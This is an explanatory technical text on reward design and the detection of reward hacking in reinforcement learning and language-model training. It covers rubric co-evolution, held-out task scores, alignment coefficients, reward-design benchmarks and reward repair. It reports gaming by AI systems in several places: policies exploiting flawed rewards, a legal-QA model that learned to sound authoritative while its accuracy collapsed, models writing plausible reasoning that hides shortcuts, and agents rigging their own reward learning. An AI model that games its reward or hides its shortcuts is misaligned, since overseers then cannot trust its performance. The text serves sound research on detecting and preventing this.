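EvoRS considers a revision every five steps, whether or not the reward has got worse. RACE uses the rewards to decide when to revise (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*). One Qwen3-8B model learns both to answer questions and to write rubrics, while a much smaller model with fixed weights does the grading.

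EvoLM, an existing approach, switches between training the policy and training the rubric writer every 50 steps. This regular revision did not prevent saturation, where every answer in a group gets the same reward. On 100 test prompts, the share of saturated groups stayed at 27–32% up to step 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000.

RACE sorts each group of eight answers before training on it. If the rewards differ enough, the policy learns from the group as usual. If both the rewards and the answers are nearly the same, RACE skips the group, because a new rubric would have little to separate. If the rewards are nearly the same but the answers differ, it treats the rubric as having failed and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Once enough groups have high rewards with little spread (about 40% at first), the model stops training as a policy and learns to write better rubrics until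 its progress stalls.

RACE rewards a new rubric for widening the gap between the scores of two stored answers. If the grader gives them 0.86 and 0.82 under the new rubric, the gap is 0.04. RACE divides this by the old gap, or by 0.05 if the old gap was smaller, and limits the result to between −1 and 1. If the old gap was 0.02, the reward is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. A rubric that reverses the order gets a negative reward. However, the order comes from the old rubric, under which the two answers scored almost the same. If that order was wrong, RACE trains the new rubric to repeat the error with a larger gap.

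RACE averaged 73.0 on eight tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM and 71.1 for the best method with fixed rubrics. Most of these tests have checkable answers, so the result depends less on a judge's preferences than the EvoRS scores do, but it is also weaker evidence about open-ended writing. The gain depends on the settings, and the average fell to 71.4 when Chen and colleagues aimed for shorter phases of policy and rubric training.

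They also compared rewards on RewardBench 2, a fixed test of telling good answers from bad ones. A conventional reward model scored 86.4, while RACE's rubrics, applied by the small grader, scored 49.2. Yet the policy trained with the reward model had the lowest average on the eight tests, at 63.5, so accuracy on a fixed set of answers was a poor guide to how well a reward would train a policy.

RACE limited saturation but didn't remove it. About 24.5% of groups still had identical rewards, with no sustained rise during training, and the average spread of rewards within a group shrank from 0.073 to 0.064. In 95.5% of the tied groups, every answer scored at least 0.8. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the policy has improved beyond what the criteria can distinguish, but some of these questions may just be easy. RACE would treat eight correct answers in different words as a rubric failure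 and train the rubric to prefer one of them.

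## How can the mismatch be detected during training?

RACE checks the rewards themselves for signs of mismatch, and identical scores across a group are a fairly good sign of saturation. But rewards can stay well spread while favouring the wrong behaviour. They then look normal, so detecting the problem requires separate information about how well the agent does the task.

### Why the reward curve isn't enough

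People usually follow a training run by plotting the average reward. In the warehouse, this curve more than doubles as the robot learns to stand by the faulty scanner, but it would look the same if the robot had learned to do that much more useful work. The curve plots the total of true reward and average error. Training raises this total whether the increase comes from the task or from the error, so a longer or smoother rise doesn't show which one grew. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training language models, mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

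The basic check is to plot a second curve, showing a task score not used in training. For the warehouse, this score could be the number of parcels customers confirm receiving. For a robot hand, it could be the share of successful attempts, and for a language model, the accuracy on questions with known answers.

| Reward | Task score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays near zero | Stays near zero | The agent gets no useful signal |
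| Rises | Stays flat or falls | The agent earns reward without doing the task |
| Rises | Rises | The reward has guided the agent well so far |
| Rises | Rises, then falls | The agent has moved on to behaviour that the reward overrates |

The patterns need different repairs. When both curves stay near zero, the agent may never have reached a reward, so shaping or an easier starting task might help. The cause may also be a simple bug. For a language model whose reward is stuck at zero, Verma suggests first checking the code that extracts the answer from the text. When reward rises and the task score falls, the suggested first step is to examine each part of the reward separately and look at the model's behavior.

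### How often does each pattern occur?

*Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) counted the two failures among rewards that language models had written for 20 simulated robot-hand tasks. Many of the rewards came from the Eureka system. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write batches of reward programs from a task description and the simulator's source code, and trained a policy on each. The system keeps the program whose policy gets the best task score and asks the language model to improve it, using a record of how the task score and each part of the reward changed during training.

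Of Eureka's rewards, 21.2% gave no useful signal, so reward and success both stayed near zero. Another 10.4% led to high reward without success. The figures for URDP, a similar system that adds a statistical search, were 12.6% and 4.7%.

One of the tasks was to open a pair of scissors. The language model included a reward for the scissors being open, and the agent collected this reward by holding them slightly open, without finishing the task. In another task, two hands had to lift a pot, and the language model rewarded the pot's upward speed. Yang and colleagues found that the speed signal was too erratic while the hands were touching the pot, and the agent learned nothing.

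These percentages give a rough idea of how common the failures are. They cover the rewards that the systems generated, and Eureka's selection by task score should discard many of the bad ones. The remaining 68.4% of Eureka's rewards avoided both failures but may not all have worked well. Yang and colleagues also used DeepSeek-V3.2 instead of GPT-4 to write the rewards, and they propose a competitor to both systems.

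### When the curves separate late

A check early in training can miss a mismatch that develops later. In a medical training run described in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model's rubric score and an independent score rose together until about step 240, when the rubric score was about 60% and the independent score was 31.2%. By step 600, the rubric score had reached 72%, but the independent score had fallen to about 28%. In a science run, the independent score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

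*Predictable GRPO* (2026) plots progress on held-out questions against progress in the training reward, which can show when the two begin to separate. The line follows the diagonal when both advance at the same pace and bends below it when the held-out score lags. Two models trained with groups of four answers stayed well below the diagonal, while another trained with groups of 16 followed it closely.

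Held-out questions are a good test for tricks that work only on the training questions. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes training data with accidental hints that reveal the answer. In two of its reasoning tasks, training accuracy rose sharply while test accuracy stagnated or fluctuated. But if the same faulty reward grades the held-out questions, a trick that works on both sets will raise both scores. The paper warns that a model can write plausible reasoning that hides the shortcut, so reading its answers may not be enough.

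The second method checks whether individual answers with higher rewards are also better. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, compute the correlation between reward and task score over a sliding window of recent answers. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar correlation to define reward hacking, but they measure it on the base policy's behaviour instead of the current policy's. A value near 1 is healthy, and a value near 0 means that reward barely tracks quality. The correlation also falls towards 0 when either score hardly varies, so it can't distinguish an exploited reward from a saturated one.

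### A flat task score can hide a collapse

Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a deliberately poor reward, based on length and the number of citations and legal terms but not on whether the answer was right. During training, the average reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7. The task score, which was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, stayed close to zero throughout, as did its correlation with the reward.

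The model's accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2% during training, although it seemed only to have learned to sound like a lawyer. Before training, it answered 90% of the questions (50% right, 40% wrong) and had an average task score of 0.10. Afterwards, it answered only 10.9% (7.2% right, 3.7% wrong) and averaged 0.03. The task curve barely moved because a model that guesses gets almost the same score as one that doesn't answer. Plotting the share of questions answered would have revealed the change at once.

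The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, but the model had to stop after 256 tokens, which is fewer than 308 words. It learned to use all 256 tokens, so its answer, which came on the last line, was often cut off. Sahoo and Shenk didn't test a higher limit, so they can't tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer.

Small tests can also mislead. On the 320 questions, the trained model was right on 65.7% of those it answered, up from 55.6%. On a set of 84 questions, the same measure fell from 54.2% to 20%, but the trained model had answered only five of them. Verma describes a test whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. This is unsurprising, since a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points with 36 questions and about 4 with 500.

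### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

Many tasks have no convenient score, but a person can still say which of two attempts is better. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward agrees with such judgements. Some practitioners saw this score when they tuned the reward for landing a spacecraft.

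A person ranks a set of recorded attempts, or just some pairs of them. The reward function then ranks the same attempts by their return. The coefficient is

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X<sub>0</sub> is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y<sub>0</sub> is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

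The earlier car gets 10 points for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A driver that arrives 90% of the time and crashes otherwise averages 4 points. The reward ranks safe arrival first, then this risky driver, then the parked car, then a driver that always crashes. Most people would put the parked car ahead of the risky driver. This reverses one of the six pairs in the reward's ranking, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

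Ties also lower the coefficient, so it can detect saturation. Suppose the warehouse robot again gets full marks for any delivery under five minutes, and its deliveries take two, three, four and six minutes. The first three get the same reward, so three of the six pairs are tied. The reward ranks the other three pairs correctly, so the coefficient is 3/√(6 × 3), or about 0.71.

Computing the coefficient doesn't require training a policy or knowing the true reward. Harmless changes to the reward also don't affect it. In tasks that never end, for instance, potential-based shaping leaves it unchanged as long as the attempts in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. A measure that compared rewards step by step would count such shaping as an error.

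In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for a version of the food-and-water task used by Booth and colleagues. When they saw only the rewards and a ranking of 12 recordings, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% with a chart comparing the rankings. Their ratings of mental workload fell from 3.2 to about 2 on a seven-point scale. Because the ranking came from the task's own score, the study doesn't show whether people could produce a correct ranking themselves.

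The follow-up study with the spacecraft used a person's judgements. Muslimani and colleagues report a 30% lower workload for the group that saw the coefficient, in addition to the higher landing rate already described. They also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. This may produce good rewards, but the coefficient computed on those same comparisons is no longer an independent check.

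### Use behaviour from the current policy

A coefficient of 1 applies only to the attempts that the person ranked. Muslimani and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that using attempts from only one region can hide misalignment elsewhere, and they recommend collecting varied behaviour from agents trained on different rewards. This is sensible when choosing a reward before training, but during training the policy may do things that none of those agents did.

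In early recordings, for example, the warehouse robot spends almost no time in the corner. The reward ranks these shifts by the amount of useful work, as a manager would, so its coefficient is 1. In three shifts from a later policy, the robot spends 0%, 10% and 30% of its time in the corner.

| Time in the corner | True reward per step | Reward used in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
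| 30% | 0.7 | 2.2 |

The manager's ranking of every pair is the reverse of the reward's, so the coefficient is −1. Neither the reward function nor the manager's preferences have changed.

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a related problem when people's comparisons train the reward. The test agent had to cross a square area to a goal. One standard method picked clips for people to compare at random from everything the agent had done so far, and another picked the clips on which several reward networks disagreed most. Both often chose clips from places that the current policy no longer visited. These comparisons might improve the reward model overall, but they did little to help the agent with its current behavior.

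Choosing clips from recent behaviour made learning faster. In simulated walking and running tasks, results got worse when Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the clips from the agent's whole history instead. These experiments measured learning, but the same reasoning applies to choosing clips for detecting a mismatch.

Using only recent behaviour also has drawbacks. Late in training, the attempts may look so similar that a person can't rank them reliably. A reward can also match human rankings of the current policy's attempts but fail with a policy that is just starting to learn, which is why McKinney and colleagues trained new policies from scratch. One solution is to keep some old recordings and compute a separate coefficient for each stage of training. A high value on the old recordings and a low one on the new would suggest that the policy has moved beyond the behaviour the reward can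 score accurately.

### What a benchmark of reward design found

Eureka's cycle of writing, training on and revising a reward has many variants. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) presents BIRD, a benchmark that runs these variants under the same conditions. In each round, a language model writes several reward programs without seeing the task's original reward, which the paper calls the reference reward. BIRD can screen the programs for errors before it trains a policy on each one. It then evaluates the policies, selects the most promising reward and gives the language model feedback for the next round.

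The screening can't replace training. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, all eight programs passed the checks, but the resulting success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

The study compared Eureka with five other published methods on 21 robot-control tasks. Most methods trained 40 policies per search. REvolve, which keeps several separate populations of rewards, did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and the differences among the other methods were mostly unclear. In a separate test of 30 design choices, only four clearly helped. Feedback on each part of the reward, a central feature of Eureka, did not clearly help the language models write better rewards, though it may still help a person find the part that an agent is exploiting.

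The researchers also measured how similar each generated reward was to the reference reward, after removing differences due to potential-based shaping. Further revisions generally didn't bring the two closer. Similarity hardly predicted how well a policy would do, with correlations of −0.08 and 0.08 on two groups of tasks, so comparing a new reward with a trusted one is a poor substitute for looking at the policy it produces.

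Two of the researchers then watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each policy. They rated whether each robot completed its task and whether it did so naturally, meaning in the way they expected. In the tasks where a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 policies got more than 75% of the reference reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and the clips show robots flailing as they move.

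Poor training could have caused the strange movements, so the researchers also wrote two simple control programs by hand. One made the robot hop while facing backwards, and the other made it rock in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies, which shows that the reference reward itself has loopholes.

The ratings are weaker evidence than the hand-written programs. Only two people rated the clips, and both co-wrote the paper. Nearly all the humanoid policies looked unnatural, including those with low scores, and 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. The result shows that a high score doesn't guarantee natural movement, but not that optimizing the score made the movement worse. Across all the tasks, only 11 of the 75 clips rated successful also looked very unnatural.

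### Independent scores and human judges can fail too

Five of the six methods have access to a task score during the search, and four of them use the reference reward or a success measure to decide which reward to keep. Even if no policy trains on that score directly, repeated selection favours rewards whose policies exploit the score's flaws, so the score gradually loses its independence and becomes another target.

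A second score that isn't used for selection can reveal the mismatch. In one BIRD task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but poorly on a separate reward based on patients' preferences, because at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a 300 kg load, which would cause severe pain.

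The second score also has to measure the right thing. Sahoo and Shenk checked whether their legal model's citations had a plausible format, with page numbers and years in the right range. Every case name they extracted from the trained model's answers passed. But a plausible format doesn't show that a case exists, so they recommend looking up citations in a legal database.

Human raters can catch some problems that scores miss, but they can judge only what they can see. In BIRD, their ratings of task completion correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for simple object-handling tasks, but only at 0.36 for assisting patients. From video, a rater often can't tell whether the tool is touching the patient, let alone how hard it is pressing. The correlation was even lower for humanoid robots, at 0.26, partly because the score gave credit for movements people didn't regard as walking. The two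 raters also agreed less about naturalness than about completion.

Replacing the people with a model that interprets video doesn't solve this. For poor policies, the automatic judge in BIRD was about as close to the benchmark score as people were, but its average error nearly doubled for the best policies, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sample was small, so this difference is uncertain, but if it is real, the judge is least reliable late in training, when an engineer most needs to tell good behaviour from an exploit. The judge also scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, which the researchers noticed only when they watched the clips themselves. They recommend giving automatic judges direct measurements, such as the robot's speed, when the video doesn't show what matters.

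## Should the reward change as the policy changes?

A collision penalty low enough for a beginner is too lenient for a skilled driver, so raising the penalty as the driving improves seems sensible. EvoRS applies the same idea to rubrics, and a new policy trained on the final rubrics from the start did worse. But each change to the reward disrupts the learning that depends on it, and most proofs about reward shaping assume that the shaping bonus stays fixed.

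A fixed reward can also look as if it is changing. In the grid world where the agent collects four flags, the potential of a square depends on how many flags the agent has, so the same square has a higher potential later in an episode. Bahrpeyma classes this as fixed shaping because the number of flags is part of the state and the rule never changes. The ordinary theorem still applies. The harder cases are those in which a person or an algorithm rewrites the rule during training.

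### Fading out a bonus

The simplest change is to give the policy a bonus early in training and then reduce it to zero. Even a potential-based bonus can reward useless behaviour when it is reduced this way. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the robot in the corridor gets the usual bonus at full weight for ten steps and no bonus after that. A robot that walks ten steps forward and ten steps back earns 1 point on the way out and loses nothing on the way back. A robot that stands still earns 0, so the bonus now favours a pointless trip.

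The remedy is to put the weight inside the potential. If w<sub>k</sub> is the weight at step *k*, the bonus becomes

$$F_k = \gamma\,w_{k+1}\Phi(s') - w_k\Phi(s)$$

When the weight drops from 1 to 0, each robot receives −Φ(*s*) for the square it is on. The robot that walked is 10 steps from the goal and receives 1 point, for a total of 2. The robot that stood still is 20 steps away and receives 2 points, so their totals are equal again.

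Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this works for any potential that changes over time, as long as each step uses the potential at departure for the state the agent leaves and the potential at arrival for the state it enters. The terms then cancel as before if the potentials stay bounded and are zero where an episode ends. None of the schedule-based methods in Bahrpeyma's review uses this paired form. That does no harm if the weight changes only between episodes, because the potential is then fixed within each episode.

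People often find it easier to say which actions are good than to give every state a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn such advice into a potential automatically, called dynamic potential-based advice. A second set of Q-values, Φ, learns from the advice with its sign reversed, and the agent receives

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s',a') - \Phi_t(s,a)$$

Once Φ has settled, this bonus equals the advice itself. An agent that gets 1 point of advice for each step to the right receives 1 extra point for each such step, and this kind of bonus can change the best policy.

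Because the potential depends on the action, the agent has to add it back to its Q-values before it compares actions. Behboudian and colleagues show that the agent has to add back the potential's current value, because the bonuses that follow an action cancel except for the potential at that moment. In the original proof, Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the amount to add back was the potential's initial value, so starting at zero would make the correction unnecessary. This holds only for the first action the agent ever takes.

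They tested this in a grid of four squares, with a reward of 1 at the goal, a discount factor of 0.3 and an adviser that gave 1 point for moving away from the goal. From a square beside the goal, entering it earns 1, but moving away and back forever earns 1 + 0.3<sup>2</sup> + 0.3<sup>4</sup> + …, or about 1.10. The agent failed to learn the best policy, and more exploration didn't help. With the correct term added back, it learned the best policy, but good advice now slowed it down. Good advice keeps pushing Φ lower, so the latest value takes away more than the earlier bonuses gave.

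Behboudian and colleagues' own method, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward only, learns a separate value A(*s*, *a*) from the advice, and chooses the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + \xi\,A(s,a)$$

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of episodes. Suppose going left is worth 0.6 and going right 0.5, but an adviser gives going right an advice value of 1. The agent goes right while ξ is above 0.1 and left after that. The bad advice affects what the agent tries but never enters its estimates of each action's value for the task.

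With PIES, the agent found the best policy in the small grid despite the bad advice, and good advice sped up learning in a 20-by-20 grid and in a pole-balancing task. But the researchers chose how fast the advice faded separately for each case. In the small grid, its weight reached zero after five episodes for bad advice and after 50 for good advice. A designer who already knew whether the advice was good would have little need for the method. The guarantee also requires that the agent can learn from the task reward alone, which may be why fading out the exploration bonus failed in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

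### Letting task performance set the bonus

Instead of following a schedule, an algorithm can measure whether the bonus helps. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, blend the task reward *r* and a designer's bonus *b* into

$$r_\phi(s,a) = \phi_1(s,a) + \phi_2(s)\,r(s,a) + \phi_3(s)\,b(s,a)$$

and let training choose the three φ terms. If the bonus is misleading in some state, φ<sub>3</sub> can go to zero there or turn negative. Training runs on two levels:

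$$\max_{\phi,\,\gamma'}\; J(\theta) - \lambda\gamma' \qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta = \text{Alg}(r_\phi,\gamma')$$

The inner level uses an ordinary learning algorithm, Alg, to train a policy θ on the blended reward with a discount factor γ′. The outer level adjusts φ and γ′ to raise J, the trained policy's return under the task reward alone.

The penalty λγ′ helps choose among the many blends that could lead to the same good policy, including one that ignores the bonus completely. It favours a small discount factor, which makes the agent short-sighted. A short-sighted agent can do well at the task only if the blended reward immediately indicates which action is good, so the penalty favours blends that make learning easier.

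The hard part is working out how a change in φ would affect the policy at the end of training. Gupta and colleagues use the fact that, once the inner training has converged, its average update Δ is zero. If φ changes slightly, the policy has to change by just enough to bring the update back to zero:

$$\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\phi} + \frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\theta}\,\frac{d\theta}{d\phi} = 0$$

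Solving this for dθ/dφ gives the direction to adjust the blend without having to record every training step. An approximation keeps the computing resources needed roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

In a small grid, the goal gave 100 points and a misguided bonus gave 50 for every visit to the centre. Adding the two rewards encouraged the agent to circle the centre. The learned blend penalised entering the centre, which removed that incentive. The table shows results from two standard tasks, in which the agent balances a pole (the best score is 500) or rocks an underpowered car up a hill (the best score is about 1).

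| Reward used in training | Pole, good advice | Pole, bad advice | Car, good advice | Car, bonus for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus simply added | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Bonus used as a potential | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Learned blend | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Only the learned blend did well in all four cases. The odd pole results in the middle row aren't evidence against potential-based shaping in general, because the advice there depended on the action and the agents apparently compared actions without adding the potential back. Each action then looks worse by the amount of its own potential, so the advice discourages the actions it was meant to encourage, whether those actions are good or bad.

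The outer loop can correct a bad bonus but not a bad task reward. In the warehouse, it could tune the bonus so that the robot reaches the faulty scanner sooner. It also doesn't by itself guarantee, as a potential does, that the best policies stay exactly the same. Bahrpeyma tabulates 21 methods of revising an added bonus. Six come with a proof of that guarantee, and none of those six chooses its bonus by measured performance. A method could in principle do both, for instance by letting the outer loop adjust only a potential.

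### Rewriting the reward for the current policy

Eureka tests each reward program by training a new policy from scratch, so a good program has to guide the robot from random movements to the finished skill. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* that this test is needlessly hard. In their system, ROSKA, a language model writes new rewards each round, but training continues from the best policy so far, so a new reward only has to improve that policy.

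A policy that has trained for a long time on one reward can be slow to adapt to another. ROSKA therefore mixes the old network's weights with random ones:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{best}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{random}}$$

The policy keeps everything it has learned when α = 1 and starts afresh when α = 0. For each new reward, the system tries 12 values of α in short training runs, using the early results to decide which values to try next. It then trains the most promising policies for longer and keeps the best one only if it outperforms the previous best.

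Across six simulated robot tasks, ROSKA improved on Eureka by an average of 95.3% while using 89% as much training data. This average is based on a scale where a policy trained on the plain task reward scores 0 and one trained on a human-written reward scores 1. In raw task scores, the gain ranged from 18% for a four-legged walker to 174% for a robot arm opening a cabinet.

| Share of old weights kept | Four-legged walker | Humanoid | Robot hand |
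|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| Half | 11.0 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| All | 11.1 | 6.2 | 21.6 |
| Chosen by search | 12.1 | 9.1 | 24.3 |

Keeping all the old weights more than doubled the robot hand's score, but the humanoid did worse than if it had started afresh, and its results varied widely between runs. Carrying over the policy clearly matters, but it is less clear that rewriting the reward does, because a policy carried from round to round also gets more training in total than one that restarts each time. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the first round's reward and giving the policy the same extra training and mixing. Caution is sensible because BIRD found that most additions to Eureka's basic cycle brought no clear gain.

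Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024), in *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, keep the terms of the reward fixed and change only their weights. A language model first writes a reward program with adjustable weights. At regular intervals during training, the system describes about ten attempts in words, some from the latest policy and some from earlier experience, and the language model ranks them. If the reward ranks them differently, the system searches for weights that reduce the disagreement. If the rankings agree but the robot still rarely succeeds, the language model suggests which weights to raise or lower, and the system accepts new values only if they create no new disagreements.

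In tasks such as picking up a cube, the reward weights changed as the robot progressed, first emphasising approaching the object, then gripping it firmly, then carrying it to the goal. In the cabinet task, a high reward for reaching the handle could lead the robot to hold it without pulling, because a clumsy pull would lose contact. The language model ranked attempts by how far the door or drawer had moved, so the weight on pulling rose.

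With fixed weights, the robot almost never learned to pick up the cube. In a chair-pushing task, success rose from 69% with fixed weights to about 75% with either kind of update alone and 84% with both. The cabinet-door task left little room for improvement, with success rates of 97% and 99%. Zeng and colleagues also trained a policy on only the final cube-picking weights and report that it may perform worse than one trained on the changing weights. This agrees with the EvoRS result and makes sense because a reward that stresses carrying is little help to a robot that can't yet grip. However, this comparison covers only one task and, like the EvoRS experiment, didn't test a planned sequence of changes.

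The method depends on how well the language model ranks the attempts, and the ranking relies on a description of each attempt's final moment. If the task is to walk in an S shape, a robot that does so would get the same description as one that walks straight to the same spot.

### Correcting the reward where it pays too much

Rewriting the whole reward risks spoiling the parts that work. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy and learn a correction *g* to add to it:

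$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

In each round, Preference-Based Reward Repair trains a policy on the current reward and pairs its attempts with those of a reference policy, such as an older system or a simple set of rules. A person picks the better attempt in each pair. The method then fits *g* to all the comparisons so far.

A comparison alone doesn't show where the error lies. Say the warehouse robot spends 30% of a shift in the corner with the faulty scanner, so the proxy gives it 2.2 points a step, while the reference robot works normally for 1 point a step. The manager prefers the reference robot. To agree with the manager, *g* could cut the reward for the corner, or it could raise the reward for ordinary work above 5 points a step. The training loss favours the cut:

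$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\overline{\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]}_{\text{agree}} + \lambda_2\,\overline{\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big]}_{\text{disagree}}$$

L<sub>pref</sub> is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, *g*(τ) is the total correction over an attempt τ, and bars denote averages. The λ<sub>1</sub> term discourages corrections to pairs that the proxy already ranked as the person did. Where the proxy and the person disagreed, the λ<sub>2</sub> term discourages changes to the better attempt, so most of the correction applies to the worse one. A correction of −5 in the corner brings the first robot's average down to 0.7, its true value. Both λ terms shrink over the rounds, in case the proxy's errors are not mainly rewards that are too high.

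Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the repair method on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the tomato-watering grid. In all four, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and learning a correction with the ordinary loss. After two updates it was well ahead in every task except traffic, where it tied with one alternative. Several alternatives swung between good and bad policies as they collected more comparisons. The repair method was steadier, and it still did at least as well as the others with a random reference policy.

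The results come from three training runs per task. A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons, with some random errors. Real people would probably do worse at comparing a whole pandemic or several days of insulin doses. Once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is provably at least as good as the reference policy, but the proof assumes error-free judgements and comparisons of every possible pair of attempts.

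Unlike the final EvoRS reward, the repaired rewards worked reliably for new policies. Training for longer than during the repair maintained or improved performance in traffic and pandemic control, but eventually made the policy worse in the insulin task. The corrections cover behaviour that appeared during the repair, and a policy that trains for longer can develop behaviour they don't cover.

### What a changing reward costs

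Many algorithms store past steps with their rewards and learn from them again later. If the reward has changed in the meantime, the stored rewards are out of date. Suppose the robot's first step along the corridor earned a bonus of 0.119, from potentials of −2.0 and −1.9, and the designer later doubles every potential. Recomputing the bonus with both new potentials gives 0.238, the correct new value. A program that updates only the potential at the end of the step gives 0.99 × (−3.8) + 2.0 = −1.76, which heavily penalizes a step in the right direction.

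Bahrpeyma points out that problems remain even when the program tracks its bonuses carefully. If the program keeps the original bonuses, each is correct for the moment when the agent earned it, but the agent learns from a mixture of many versions. If the program recomputes every bonus with the latest potential, the versions match, but the agent faces a new learning problem after each revision. Changing the potential rarely and emptying the store each time limits both problems but discards experience. The review found no controlled study of which option works best.

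PPO doesn't reuse old experience in this way, but its critic still has to adjust when the reward changes. Suppose the critic predicts 10 points from a situation and a stricter reward now gives 6 for the same behaviour. Until the critic adjusts, ordinary behaviour scores below its prediction, and training pushes the policy away from that behaviour. GRPO is less affected by either problem, because it has no critic and compares new answers scored by the same version of the reward. That may be one reason revising a rubric every few steps is practical for language models.

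The guarantees that survive depend on how the reward changes.

| Kind of change | What the theory still guarantees | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A potential changes over time | The same policies are best | Each step pairs the right versions, and the potential is zero at the end of an episode |
| The influence of advice or a prior belief fades to zero | The agent ends up with a best policy | The underlying algorithm would find one unaided |
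| A potential based on the agent's whole history rises towards a limit | The policy eventually comes as close to the best as desired | The potential is bounded and never falls |
| An outer loop selects the bonus by task score | Nothing comparable, in the methods reviewed | |
| A new reward replaces the old one | Nothing, without a separate proof | |

In the first row, the potential may come from the agent's own value estimates, as in Adamczyk and colleagues' method. The theorem then applies to a larger problem whose state includes those estimates, so it doesn't guarantee that the original task keeps its best policies. Retrained reward models, rewritten reward programs and revised rubrics all belong in the last row, so the only way to check them is with an outside measure of the task.

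### When the agent can influence its own reward

If the reward depends on what happens during training, the agent may be able to steer that reward. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns what its reward is while pursuing it. The paper's simplest example is a child who finds out which career to follow by asking a parent.

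Suppose a child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child asks one of them, and the answer becomes the reward. Banking is easy and would earn 10 points under the banker reward, while medicine is hard and would earn 1 point under the doctor reward. A child who wants the highest score asks the mother. The child already knows what she will say, so the child learns nothing by asking and only selects the easier goal.

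Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 2 points under either reward. The child still asks her, because 10 − 2 = 8 is more than 1. Yet asking the father and becoming a banker anyway would have scored 2 points more under both of the rewards the child could have adopted, banker and doctor.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can shift which reward it should expect to learn. The safest remedy is to make the reward a fact about the world that the agent can discover but not alter. For example, if a child's parents had sealed their joint decision in an envelope the day before, the child would get the same decision whichever parent they asked.

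Most of the methods described above give an agent little incentive to influence how its reward is revised, because they train on separate episodes and an action gets no credit for changing the reward in a later round. The danger is greater for an agent that learns continuously over one long run, or that plans ahead and understands how people will revise its reward.

Human trainers can create a similar incentive by accident. Bahrpeyma cites work by MacGlashan and colleagues showing that trainers tend to praise an agent for improving on its current level, so the same action earns less praise as the agent gets better. An agent that maximised total praise could gain by getting worse and then improving again, like the robot stepping back and forth in the corridor. MacGlashan and colleagues avoid this by treating praise as a judgement that an action was better than the agent's usual behaviour,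 not as a reward to add up.

### When to revise and when to stop

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Steven Byrnes describes a dilemma about a future AI whose motivations adjust over time to match its reward. If the adjustment continues indefinitely, the motivations come to fit the reward's mistakes as well as its intended content, and the AI exploits those mistakes. If the adjustment stops early, the AI keeps whatever motivations it has at that point, which may depend on the order of its experiences and may not extend sensibly to new situations.

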